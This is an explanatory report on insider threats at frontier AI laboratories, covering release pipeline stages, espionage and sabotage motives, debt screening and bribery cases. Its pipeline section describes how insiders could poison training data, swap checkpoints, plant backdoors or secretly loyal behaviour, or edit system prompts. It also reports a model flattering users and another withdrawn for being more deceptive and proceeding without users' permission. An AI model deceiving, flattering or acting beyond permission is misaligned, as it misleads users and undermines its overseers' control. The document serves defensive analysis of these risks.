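# Insider Threat at Frontier AI Laboratories: Motives and Control of the Release Pipeline

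## Who insiders are and how a model reaches the public

Frontier AI laboratories, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. To do this, they give many people access to code, data and computers that a competitor or a foreign government would pay a great deal to reach. An insider is anyone with legitimate access to an organization's systems, premises or information, including permanent staff, contractors and interns. Insider risk is the chance that an insider causes harm through that access, on purpose or by mistake.

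Official definitions of "insider" differ in how many people they include. *Defining Insider Threats*, a page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), includes vendors, custodians, repair staff and people whose access has ended. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) reserves the word for a person who betrays trust. The British government's personnel-security authority used a similarly narrow definition until 2023, when it adopted one that covers everyone with access. The broad definition works better for software releases, because a company grants permissions long before anyone has thought of abusing them.

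Insiders are dangerous mostly because they have working credentials, know how the organization and its security work, and in some cases can give orders to others. An outsider who wants to copy a model or plant something in it has to break in first. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which closes a US intelligence research programme on hidden triggers in AI models, notes that an insider skips that step. Martin and Mercer expect the worst harm from insiders recruited and directed by a foreign intelligence service or a criminal group.

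### Theft, sabotage and covert alteration

Information security traditionally sorts harms by the property they damage: confidentiality, integrity or availability. Stealing a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, breaks confidentiality. The thief takes a copy and the original keeps working, so users notice nothing. An attack on availability stops a service or a training run. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out that companies already work hard to prevent outages because outages cost them revenue. Integrity means that nobody has altered code, data or weights without authorization, and it is the property most at stake when a company releases a model. Banerjee and Aarne think it gets too little attention from industry and government.

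Sabotage means deliberate damage to a system's function or integrity, as opposed to theft of information. Crude sabotage might crash a training run or make the model worse than it should be. Covert alteration is subtler, because the model works well but also does something its maker never authorized. Banerjee and Aarne call this "subversion" and describe several grades of it. A model might lean toward one political side, which testers can find by asking enough political questions. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a certain phrase or setting appears, and then it might write insecure code. The gravest case is a secretly loyal model, which *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines as one that advances a particular actor's interests without the knowledge of its operators, auditors or users. That actor could be a foreign state or an executive at the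 company that built the model.

Covert changes are harder to find in a model than in ordinary software. Nobody can read weights the way a reviewer reads code for malicious lines, because a model's behavior comes from patterns it learned across an enormous dataset. Banerjee and Aarne cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

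### One release, step by step

OpenAI has published an unusually full account of one release, because it went wrong. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Nobody sabotaged the update, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) follows it from training to withdrawal, and an insider's change would have gone through the same steps. Companies say much less about which employees can change what. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies give regulators a confidential count of the people at each level of access: those who can only query a model, those who can retrain it, and those who can reach the weights. For now, this section has to rely on the usual division of work rather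 than any company's actual list.

A model starts as source code and data. Research engineers write the training code. Data teams collect text, buy some of it from suppliers, and filter out junk and malicious material. A bad change at this stage could let poisoned documents into the dataset or weaken the filter that should catch them. Outsiders can also try to poison the dataset by posting text where the company is likely to collect it, but they cannot know whether it will get past the filters, which an insider can read in advance.

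The code then runs for weeks or months on a training cluster, a large set of linked processors. The researchers who launch runs and the infrastructure engineers who maintain the cluster can typically stop jobs, change settings or replace the running code. Tampering at this point mostly wastes time and money, because runs fail or models learn more slowly while colleagues search for an accidental bug. OpenAI narrowed access to its clusters in August 2026, after AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that stay active even when nobody needs them, and removed potentially vulnerable shared services. OpenAI did this to contain its models, but fewer standing privileges should also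 limit what a disloyal employee could do.

During training, the system regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at one point in time. Anyone who can write to that storage could damage a checkpoint or replace it. Damage is usually detectable. For instance, adding random noise to the weights sharply increases the model's prediction errors, which engineers can compare with the errors they logged when they saved the file. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about a swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and substitutes it for the real one. A well-made substitute would perform normally, so to detect it the company needs a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file that changes if even one number in the file changes.

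Post-training turns the raw model into an assistant. At OpenAI this means training on ideal responses, written by people or by existing models, and then reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's responses and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The post-training team chooses the examples, the signals and the weight each signal carries. In the April 2025 update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. That change and several others had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. A malicious adjustment can alter a model's character as much as these well-meant ones did. Banerjee and Aarne write that most post-training data is private, so poisoning it usually takes an insider, and that companies probably vet it less strictly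 than text from the public internet. In one attack they describe, an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned samples even when given an exact description of how the poisoning worked.

Staff use and test a model before its public release. Delaney and colleagues report about six months of internal use for GPT-4 and at least six weeks for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Some insiders work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters. For the GPT-4o update, OpenAI ran automated tests of ability and safety, had experienced staff chat with the model, and tried it on a small number of users. The people who run evaluations control the test questions, the grading software and the pass marks. A dishonest change to any of these can let a bad model through without altering the model itself. Honest testing can also let a bad model through. When OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update,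 it had no deployment test for sycophancy, the automated results looked good, and some expert testers said only that the model felt slightly off.

Approval rests with a few senior people. In April 2025 they gave trial users' reactions more weight than testers' unease and approved the launch, a decision OpenAI later called wrong. The process has since grown stricter. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment), with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next and a board committee that may oversee the decisions. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, in the newsletter thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to proceed without users' permission. An insider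 at this step could approve a model on the basis of a false record or overrule the people who object. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives here because executives can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need.

The release pipeline begins after approval and includes all the steps and systems between a trained model or finished code and what users receive. Release engineers package the weights with the software that will run them. An automated process called the build produces that software from source files. The build configuration is the set of files and settings that specify what to include, which steps to run and where to send the result. The company then signs the package cryptographically so that its servers can check that the file they load is the one it signed. This check detects changes made after signing, but if someone alters the package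 or the build configuration beforehand, the company signs the altered version and the check passes.

Serving software loads the model onto machines around the world and carries messages between it and users. The engineers who operate this software can direct traffic to different versions of the model, which is how OpenAI rolled out its update to everyone over April 24 and 25. A malicious engineer could send users to the wrong model, switch off a safety filter or copy private conversations.

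The last stage is the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a deployed model before any user's message. It is ordinary text, so changing it requires no training. When OpenAI's staff saw on Sunday, April 27 that the update was misbehaving, they changed the system prompt late that night. They began restoring the old model on Monday, which took around 24 hours. A hostile edit could slant the model's answers on a subject or, as Banerjee and Aarne note, supply the trigger for a backdoor that someone planted months earlier.

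### Why the last steps attract a saboteur

The obvious attraction for a saboteur is the number of people a change can reach. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time of the flattery episode, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and they all got the same default behavior. A saboteur who edits a system prompt can use the same fast route that OpenAI's staff took that Sunday night, while one who poisons training data has to wait months to learn whether it worked.

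A late change also arrives after most of the tests. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, to make answers shorter. In combination with other prompt changes, it hurt the quality of the code. This was an honest mistake that nobody wished to hide, but it lasted four days before the company withdrew the instruction on April 20. Anthropic wrote that neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use had at first reproduced the problems caused by this and two other faults that spring. According to InfoQ (2026), this was partly because employees were running different builds from the public's and the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality from prompt changes. Anthropic now plans broader tests for every system prompt change and gradual rollouts.

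Users have little ability to catch what the company misses. They cannot inspect the weights, usually cannot see the system prompt, and have good reason to assume that the company meant to send whatever they receive. Even when Claude Code's users did complain, Anthropic found it hard to distinguish their reports from normal feedback.

The release steps, by contrast, are few, and a company can watch them closely. It can hash the approved weights and keep checking that its servers run only that version. Weights in training offer no such fixed reference because they change constantly. Banerjee and Aarne expect that storing enough detail to audit every training step would create major storage bottlenecks. They rank poisoned training data as the greater danger, partly because tampering with finished weights is easier to detect. That ranking seems right for an attacker who wants a backdoor to stay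 hidden for years, but a disgruntled employee about to leave would do better to target the end of the pipeline.

### Motives and the critical path

Intelligence services traditionally group the motives for betraying an employer or a country under the acronym MICE, for money, ideology, coercion and ego. Money covers both financial distress, meaning debts or losses a person cannot meet from income, and the wish to be richer. Ideology covers political and moral conviction. Coercion means threats or blackmail, and ego means the desire to feel important or to prove oneself cleverer than the people in charge. Lists of workplace motives usually add grievance. CISA describes insiders who want to "get even" over a missed promotion or bonus, or a dismissal.

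Writers on AI laboratories pick different motives from this list. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says insiders can be compromised through financial pressure, foreign recruitment and ideology. Delaney and colleagues mention grievance, ideology and work for a foreign adversary. Banerjee and Aarne largely dismiss money as a reason to alter a model covertly, since stealing the weights or running ordinary cybercrime would pay better. They consider one lucrative scheme, in which an insider biases a model that financial firms consult and then trades on the result, but judge it too much trouble for the return. So the likely motive may depend on the act, with money more likely to motivate theft than covert alteration. Bribery complicates this, because a foreign service can have a political purpose while the employee it pays only wants to clear a debt.

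A motive does not explain why one indebted or resentful employee does harm and thousands of others never do. The best-known attempt to explain this is the "critical path" model. Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, published in the US intelligence journal *Studies in Intelligence* in 2015, reviewed past cases of espionage, sabotage and workplace violence and arranged their findings in a rough order.

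A person arrives with predispositions: a psychiatric or drinking problem that affects judgment, trouble getting along with others, a history of breaking rules, or ties to people with hostile interests. The person then faces stressors, which may be personal (a death in the family), professional (a bad review) or financial. Under strain, the person begins to behave in ways that colleagues notice, such as quarrelling, missing work without explanation or violating security rules. The organization responds badly, either by ignoring the signs or by reacting so harshly that it makes matters worse. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer whose company dismissed him for spying on executives' messages. He hacked the company several years later and said afterwards that his motive was the rude and angry way security staff had treated him. Infosecurity Magazine reports that CISA's revised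 insider threat guide, published in September 2026, has new material on such "adverse employee separations".

In this model, risk grows as the factors accumulate, and no single factor is enough. Debt is one of several stressors, and it matters mainly when it aggravates an existing weakness. Very few employees ever show all the factors, and those who do can still turn away from harmful acts if something in their life improves or a manager intervenes well. Shaw and Sellers meant the model to help investigators decide which worrying employees to look at first. They described the science of judging such risks as still in its infancy, with no well-established ability to predict who will act, and they presented even the order of the steps as a hypothesis for others to test.

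## What past espionage and sabotage cases show about debt, belief and grievance

The critical-path model treats debt as one stressor among several, but many people in security work consider it the main warning sign. The MICE list can't settle which view is right, because it reflects one practitioner's experience. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney, 2014) traces the list to a memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979. Researchers have since counted the motives in known cases. These cases show which pressures are most common and which kinds of harm they precede, but they come from the US government and ordinary companies, so they can't be used to estimate how often an AI laboratory should expect trouble.

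### American spies since 1947

The longest series comes from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which the US Defense Department founded in 1986 after learning that John Walker, a Navy radioman, had been spying for 20 years. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or a closely related offense. Coders used press reports, biographies and other published accounts, and assigned each person one main motive. The table groups people by the year their offense began, which may be long before their arrest.

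| Main motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Ingratiation (wanting to please someone) | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total people | 68 | 74 | 67 |

"Divided loyalties" covers attachment to another country and commitment to a cause such as communism, so it roughly matches the "ideology" in MICE. Money was the main motive for 63% of those who began spying in the 1980s, but for 37% of those who began later. In the latest group, just one more person spied mainly for money than for divided loyalties. The number who spied only for money fell even more sharply, from 26 in the 1980s to 7 since 1990.

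Part of this shift comes from a change in what counts as espionage. Herbig points out that the recent group includes more leakers, violators of export controls and unregistered foreign agents, and leakers rarely expect payment. Other explanations are that travel and the internet help people keep up foreign ties, and that more people with such ties now hold sensitive jobs. Among recent spies whose payments are known, 68% received nothing. This is weak evidence of idealism, because about half of the unpaid spies across the whole period earned nothing because the authorities stopped them before they could deliver.

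*The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), a newer PERSEREC study, selects its cases differently. It covers 83 people arrested between late 1985 and 2017 for taking Defense Department material without permission, whether or not they passed it on. Two researchers coded each case separately. They found that money motivated 40 people, ideology 25 and revenge 13, with many people having more than one motive. A few people's motives changed over time. One person started out wanting revenge, got it, and continued for the money. The study grew out of the same espionage project as Herbig's and probably shares many of its cases, so its agreement with Herbig about money is only weak independent confirmation.

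All these counts leave out people who were never caught. Martin and Mercer argue that organizations systematically underestimate insider activity because capable insiders hide it. The missing cases probably also differ from the known ones. Someone selling secrets has to find a buyer, and 28 of the 83 people in the newer study dealt with an undercover agent or informant at some point. Payments also leave traces in bank records and in visible purchases such as cars. A person who helps a government they admire and takes no money gives investigators less to find, so belief may be a more common motive than the figures suggest. Leakers are an exception, because publication reveals that someone took the material.

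### Sabotage usually follows a bad event at work

Spies mostly steal information, so they are an imperfect guide to people who damage systems. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) is the best-known study of insider sabotage. It was a joint project of the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security program at Carnegie Mellon University. The study covers 49 incidents between 1996 and 2002 in which insiders set out to sabotage an organization or harm a particular person, mostly at information and telecommunications companies. The researchers read court records and investigators' files, interviewed people involved, and traced each incident back to when the insider first had the idea.

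Eighty-five percent of the attackers had a grievance before the attack, nearly always about work, and 84% acted at least partly for revenge. A specific event or series of events set off 92% of the attacks, most often losing the job (47%), followed by a dispute with an employer (20%) and a demotion or transfer (13%). In one case, a company told a graphic artist that it planned to suspend him for absenteeism, and later that day he logged in remotely and defaced its website.

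In a more expensive case, a system administrator at a defense manufacturer resented his shrinking role in running a network he had built alone. He moved the software that ran the company's production onto a single server and bullied a coworker into giving him the only backup tapes. After the company fired him for abusing his colleagues, a logic bomb (hidden code that does damage when a set condition is met) deleted the only remaining copy of the software. The company put the cost at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people.

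Keeney and colleagues left out cases in which the insider mainly wanted to make money or steal information. Their figures for revenge therefore show that insiders who set out to cause damage are usually angry, but are little evidence of how anger compares with greed among insiders in general. The sample also favors attacks that were easy to notice. Most employers found out only when a system behaved oddly or stopped working, so someone who quietly changed a model's training data would probably never have entered a dataset like this one.

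Setbacks at work also matter among people who steal information, though less. Jaros and colleagues found that a professional event, such as a demotion or the loss of a security clearance, contributed to the decision in 20 of their 83 cases. A personal loss such as a bankruptcy or a death contributed in only 4.

In the sabotage study, 59% of the attackers were former employees or contractors, and in 26% of cases the attacker got in after leaving because the employer had not switched off their access. Closing accounts promptly would have obstructed these people whatever their motive. It would not have stopped the administrator with the logic bomb, who planted it before he was fired.

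### Aldrich Ames and the spies for Cuba

Debt only partly explains why Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to the Soviet Union, though he is the usual example of a spy driven by debt. He approached the Soviet embassy in Washington in the spring of 1985 and soon received $50,000, about what he said he needed to pay off his debts. He kept spying for almost nine years after that and became a millionaire. Fear of exposure may have made it hard to stop, but in later interviews, which Herbig quotes, Ames said he had wanted the money "because of what it said about me", which was that he was not a failure.

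The warning signs changed as Ames got richer. In 1989 he bought a house for $540,000 without a mortgage, and he drove a Jaguar on a government salary of about $70,000 a year. A colleague reported his spending that year, but the inquiry into his finances moved slowly, partly because Ames said the money came from his wife's family in Colombia. He also passed lie-detector tests in 1986 and 1991, and the FBI did not arrest him until 1994. A check for unpaid debts in 1989 would have shown him to be in excellent financial health, so a check for unexplained wealth would have been much more useful. Unexplained affluence is fairly common among known spies, and Herbig found reports of it for 21% of them.

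Neither check would have been much use against Walter Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, and his wife Gwendolyn. They spied for Cuba without pay for three decades because they believed in its revolution. Ana Montes, a Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, also spied for Cuba, because she opposed US policy in Latin America. She is one of only 11 people in the study by Jaros and colleagues whose thefts continued for more than ten years. These cases show how little financial checks can reveal when money is not the motive, though three people are too few to show that believers spy for longer. The equivalent at an AI laboratory might be an engineer convinced that the company should publish its weights, or that it should not be training the model at all.

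### Financial distress, greed and Guideline F

Surveys of spies often group debt and greed under "money", although employers need to respond to them differently. An employer can help someone who cannot pay the rent, but has no way to satisfy someone who simply wants to be richer. High salaries at AI companies probably make financial distress rarer without reducing greed much.

PERSEREC's studies disagree about whether debt or greed matters more. Herbig found reports of trouble with debt for 68 of the 209 spies (33%) and of greed, or wanting money, for 36 (17%). An immediate financial crisis seems to have set off the spying in 16 cases, the same number as a conflict at work or with another person. Jaros and colleagues found that only 21 of their 83 people had shown any of the financial behavior that US security officials look for, and concluded that the money motive came from greed and not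 from debt. That conclusion looks too strong, because both studies rely on public accounts, which often leave out private finances, so someone with no reported debt may still have been in debt.

Comparing spies with people who did not spy is more informative. EASI Consult (2010), a consultancy that reviewed the research on finances and security clearances for the US government, considers a 2003 dissertation by Thompson the most persuasive of these comparisons. Thompson compared 40 caught spies with 40 intelligence employees of similar age, sex, education, and marital and military status. Nineteen of the spies had serious financial problems, meaning bankruptcy, repossession, foreclosure, a debt lawsuit or payments more than 90 days late, compared with only 4 of the other employees. This is evidence that financial distress is associated with spying, although Thompson collected the information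 after the fact and the groups are small. Still, 21 of the 40 spies had no such problems.

Evidence from ordinary misconduct points the same way, but more weakly. EASI Consult describes a study of 2,519 federal employees, of whom 469 had reported a bankruptcy, a long-overdue debt or something similar when the government vetted them. Thirty-one percent of that group later had at least one incident of financial misconduct at work, compared with 18% of the rest. The misconduct included not paying debts and misusing company credit cards, so the study was partly using money problems to predict more money problems, and these acts are much less serious than spying or sabotage.

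The US government has written its own answer into the rules for security clearances, which people need before they can see classified information. Officials weigh the results of a background investigation against 13 guidelines, and Guideline F deals with finances. In the 2005 version, since revised, the warning signs include:

- being unable or unwilling to pay debts, or having a history of not paying them
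- running up debts through irresponsible spending, with no plan to repay
- persistently spending beyond one's means
- fraud, embezzlement or failure to file tax returns
- compulsive gambling, or money problems linked to drugs or alcohol
- wealth that known income cannot explain

Unresolved debt counts most against an applicant. Someone with a large mortgage who makes every payment does not appear on this list. Even a person who has defaulted can argue that the problem is old, that something outside their control caused it, such as a layoff or an illness, that they are paying the debt off, or that they do not owe it.

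EASI Consult explains that money problems can create a motive to sell secrets and can also be a symptom of traits, such as poor self-control, that make other misconduct more likely. A person who has agreed to a repayment plan after a medical emergency needs quick money less, and has shown some self-control by sticking to the plan. Someone who ignores letters from creditors is still under pressure and may be ignoring other obligations too. Gambling debts are more worrying than most because, according to the review, 92% of people relapse after treatment for compulsive gambling, compared with 19% to 34% after bankruptcy counseling.

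This reasoning is sensible but largely untested. EASI Consult found no study of whether people who resolve their debts later commit fewer security violations, and none that measured how accurately a person's financial history predicts such violations.

### What a debt check would find among 5,000 employees

Financial distress can be a poor screening test for spying even if the two are linked, because offenders are so rare. In an invented example, a laboratory has 5,000 staff, 5 of whom will one day deliberately harm it. Financial distress affects 40% of the offenders and 10% of everyone else, which is close to what Thompson found.

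A perfect check for distress would flag 2 of the 5 offenders. It would also flag 10% of the other 4,995 employees, or about 500 people. The share of flags that are right is therefore

2 / (2 + 499.5) ≈ 0.4%

Choosing employees at random would find an offender 0.1% of the time, so the check is four times better than chance. But it wrongly flags roughly 250 people for every offender it finds, and it misses the other 3 offenders.

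A stronger link between debt and crime would not help much. Even if all 5 offenders were in financial distress, only 1% of the flags would be right. Reducing false alarms helps more. If only 1% of innocent staff were in distress, 2 of about 52 flags would be right, or nearly 4%. This favors looking at narrower signs, such as unexplained wealth combined with unusual access to files. However, nobody knows the true rates for an AI laboratory, and the real number of future offenders could easily be 0 or 20.

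Personality tests have the same problem. Baweja, McGrath and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening*, reviewed the research and interviewed nine specialists for the Defense Department. They found solid evidence that traits such as narcissism and a tendency toward anger are related to insider attacks. They still judged it premature to test every applicant, because few people with these traits ever carry out an attack, the tests take time and expertise, and applicants have good reason to lie.

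Any check at hiring can also miss people who turn against their employer later. Of the 83 people Jaros and colleagues studied, only 9 seem to have chosen a job in order to steal from it. Most of the others apparently turned after they were hired, in some cases after a divorce, a demotion or another setback. Baweja and colleagues recommend concentrating tests on the most sensitive jobs and assessing existing employees when a colleague or manager raises a specific concern.

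### Helping, checking and watching employees

The harm from 500 false alarms depends on how the company responds to a flag. If it investigates flagged employees or removes their access, it treats about a tenth of its staff as suspects in order to find two people, but if it offers them help, most of the 500 are better off. The simplest approach is to offer everyone confidential financial counseling and emergency loans at little or no interest. People in trouble then identify themselves, and the company does not need to flag anyone.

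Such support does nothing about greed or belief, and in the example above it would reach at most 2 of the 5 offenders. A loan could have paid off Ames's debts in 1985, but if his later account is honest, it would not have dealt with his feeling of failure. The evidence that support prevents crime is indirect. Jaros and colleagues recommend employee assistance programs, and more care in bringing people back to work after serious discipline, but tested neither. The main reasons to offer loans and counseling are that they are cheap, humane and unlikely to make anything worse. If counselors routinely pass names to the security team, though, the employees with the worst debts will stay away.

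American law makes compulsory checks harder for a private company than for the government. Under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer needs a person's written permission to obtain their credit report, and must give them a copy before using it to reject or dismiss them. Federal bankruptcy law forbids private employers to fire someone solely for having gone bankrupt. Since 2012, California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has barred most employers from using credit reports in employment decisions, except for listed types of job.

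The exceptions include managers, people who handle large amounts of cash and people with access to trade secrets. The last group very likely includes an engineer who can copy model weights, but probably not a receptionist. A laboratory in California could therefore run credit checks on many of the employees it worries about most. A credit report would list loans and missed payments, but not a debt to a relative, a foreign bank account or the political views of someone like Montes.

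A more basic objection, which has some support, is that monitoring employees creates the resentment it is supposed to detect. Baweja and colleagues warn that screening can damage morale and put off applicants. Most of the saboteurs studied by Keeney and colleagues were reacting to something their employer had done, and an unfair accusation based on a credit score could provoke a similar reaction. None of these studies measured how often monitoring has provoked an attack, so the size of the effect is unknown.

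Companies can monitor systems instead of private lives. A log of every change to a model's files covers the chief executive and the newest contractor equally, and no one has to guess who is unhappy. People may still dislike the log, but it gives no one in particular a reason to feel accused.

Colleagues also notice a lot without special surveillance. Eighty percent of the saboteurs had already behaved in ways that worried someone, and in 31% of cases another person knew something of their plans or actions. Much of the worrying behavior was ordinary, such as lateness, arguments and poor work, so treating all of it as a threat would again produce false alarms. People are also reluctant to report each other. Herbig describes focus groups of government staff who did not see drinking, absences or marital trouble as clear security matters, but said they would report a colleague who kept classified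 material at home or was in touch with a foreign intelligence service. A laboratory that asks staff to report a short list of similarly clear security violations will probably receive more reports than one that asks them to look out for colleagues in debt.

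## Employees bribed or coerced by outsiders

Outsiders often approach the employee first, though Aldrich Ames took his own offer to the Soviet embassy. They can look for someone with the right access, then offer money or make threats. Court papers, police statements and company notices describe four such approaches in some detail. None involved an AI model, but the outsiders wanted kinds of access that AI companies also give their staff, such as a login to a sensitive system or a tool for looking up users.

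### Four offers of money

In the summer of 2020 Egor Kriuchkov, a 27-year-old Russian on a tourist visa, tried to recruit an employee of a company in Nevada. Elon Musk later confirmed that the company was Tesla. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Arrested for Conspiracy to Introduce Malware* (2020), Kriuchkov wanted the employee to put malicious software on the company's network so that his group could copy data and threaten to publish it unless the company paid. He promised the employee $1 million once the software was in place, and handed over a prepaid phone to keep in airplane mode until the money arrived. The department's *Russian National Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Introduce Malware* describes his repeated trips from California to Nevada over three weeks in August to persuade the employee.

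The employee told Tesla, which told the FBI. When the FBI contacted Kriuchkov, he drove overnight from Reno to Los Angeles and asked an acquaintance to buy him a plane ticket out of the country, but agents arrested him before he could leave. He pleaded guilty in March 2021. The judge sentenced him to roughly the time he had already served, followed by deportation, and acknowledged that the plot had never compromised Tesla's network. The Associated Press' *Russian to be deported after failed Tesla ransomware plot* puts the offer at $500,000, half the figure in the original complaint.

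The attackers who bribed support staff working for Coinbase, the largest US cryptocurrency exchange, got much less access from each bribe. In a video transcribed by the law firm Silver Miller, Coinbase's chief executive said that attackers had been approaching overseas support agents, "looking for a weak link". They wanted customers' details. Coinbase's *Notice of Data Breach* lists names, addresses, images of identity documents, account balances and the last four digits of social security numbers. The agents could not see passwords or private keys, so the attackers could not empty accounts directly. Instead, they used the details to pose as Coinbase and persuade customers to send them money.

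Coinbase disclosed the thefts in May 2025, after refusing the thieves' demand for $20 million. It said its own monitoring had caught the agents opening records improperly and that it had fired them. The monitoring may have been slow. Weiss (2025), in *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers*, reports on a lawsuit against TaskUs, which employed some of the agents. The customers' lawyers allege that the thefts began in September 2024, about three months before the date Coinbase had given. They also allege that the buyers paid $200 for each photograph of a customer's record, and that one worker in Indore, India, sometimes took 200 photographs a day and helped recruit colleagues. TaskUs rejects the claims and says it found only two employees who stole data, though it dismissed 226 people in Indore in January 2025. In December 2025 Coinbase's chief executive announced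 the arrest of a former agent in India, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

A third case involved C&M Software, which connects Brazilian banks to Pix, the central bank's instant payment system. In March 2025, strangers approached one of its IT workers, a 48-year-old man, at a bar near his home in São Paulo. They already knew where he worked, according to the police account in Correio Braziliense's *O maior ataque hacker da história do país* (2025). He confessed to taking R$15,000 in two payments, or about $2,700 according to Greig's *Brazilian police arrest IT worker over $100 million cyber theft*. He sold them his login for the first payment. For the second, in May, he followed their instructions for opening C&M's systems to remote access. He met only one of the buyers in person and never learned their real names.

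The thieves used that access before dawn on Monday, June 30. They made 166 transfers in five hours and took R$541 million, about $100 million, from a single institution, BMP. The amount is a police figure given in a report published by LACNIC (2025), the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean. The payment system accepted the transfers because they carried the banks' genuine digital signatures. The report's analysts think the thieves had gained access to signing keys that the banks kept at C&M. A laboratory that signs its model files would be vulnerable to the same attack if one employee's login gave access to the signing key.

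BMP found out at 4 a.m., when someone at another bank called to say that R$18 million had just arrived. C&M maintains that its systems had no technical flaw and blames the worker's shared credentials. An English summary, also from LACNIC (2025), cites logins with too many privileges and a lack of continuous monitoring as the causes. That seems the better explanation, since a junior developer's password should not give access to other companies' keys.

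From 2013 to 2015, Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa. The job gave him a tool for retrieving users' private data (Collins, 2026) and gave officials in the region an ordinary reason to talk to him. He passed a Saudi official confidential information about dissidents on the platform, and the official wired him $300,000, according to *SCOTUS* (2026), a case summary on the US federal defenders' website. The damage is hard to measure in money, because exposure could mean prison for a person criticizing the Saudi government under a false name.

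The FBI exposed Abouammo only after he had left Twitter and moved to Seattle, where he falsified a document to mislead agents. A jury convicted him in 2022, and he received a 42-month sentence. In June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction for falsifying the document because prosecutors had tried him in California instead of Washington. The court did not consider whether he sold the data.

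### Comparing the bribes with the losses

Coinbase estimated that repairs and refunds would cost $180 million to $400 million (Fortune, 2025). The lawyers in the lawsuit estimated the bribes at $500,000 or more, according to a summary on the website of MEXC, another cryptocurrency exchange.

| Case | Price | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | $1 million promised | None |
| Coinbase | $200 a photograph, at least $500,000 in total (alleged) | $180 million to $400 million (company estimate) |
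| C&M Software | R$15,000 (about $2,700) | R$541 million (about $100 million) at one institution |
| Twitter | $300,000 | Exposure of dissidents' private data |

At C&M, the loss at one institution was about 36,000 times the bribe. At Coinbase, the damage was 360 to 800 times the bribes, or less if the bribes totaled more than $500,000. These ratios overstate the return on bribery. Coinbase's estimate measures what the company had to spend, which could be much more than the thieves earned. The C&M thieves also needed months of planning, expert knowledge of the payment system and a way to launder the money, and BMP says it recovered R$160 million.

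The Coinbase figures are also hard to reconcile. The lawyers say one worker's phone held data on more than 10,000 customers, which at $200 each would have cost over $2 million, well above the $500,000 figure. Perhaps one photograph could cover several customers, the buyers paid for only some of the data, or the $500,000 is far too low.

The size of a bribe seems to depend more on what the employee earns than on what the access is worth. White, who writes a newsletter on the technology industry, cites reports that the Coinbase agents earned less than $5,000 a year. At $200 each, 25 photographs would have earned an agent more than a year's pay. Low wages could make such an offer tempting even to someone with no debts. Kriuchkov offered far more, since the gang expected a ransom of about $4 million, according to the Latin Times. But he was to pay only after the job was done, and he may never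 have meant to.

An engineer who can copy a frontier model's weights earns many times what a support agent does and would presumably want a much larger bribe. Contractors and junior staff are cheaper to bribe, and they may have valuable access too. The C&M thieves gained access to whole banks by paying a junior developer, so a laboratory needs to know what each account can reach, however minor its owner's job.

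Only the Tesla plot failed before doing harm, and it failed because the employee reported it. One case isn't enough to estimate how often employees report bribe offers, since those who quietly decline leave no record.

### Blackmail, threats to relatives and home governments

An outsider might coerce an employee by threatening to reveal an affair or hurt a relative, and a government might threaten the family of a citizen who works abroad. There is much less public evidence of coercion than of bribery. Among the American spies Herbig counted, none after 1979 acted mainly because of coercion.

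Most of what has been published about this risk at AI companies describes concerns rather than known cases. Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) raises the possibility that authoritarian governments will pressure their citizens into spying on American AI developers, but it gives no example. Its one named case involves an inducement rather than a threat. According to prosecutors, a Google engineer began taking files shortly after a Chinese start-up offered him a senior job. A security consultant whose firm sells threat assessments told The Wall Street Journal in October 2026 that hostile outsiders may be looking for personal secrets they can use to blackmail AI staff, but he named no victims.

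US prosecutors have charged people with threatening fugitives' relatives in China to force the fugitives to return. These cases show that a government can use relatives as leverage, though the aim was to bring someone home, not to obtain a company's files.

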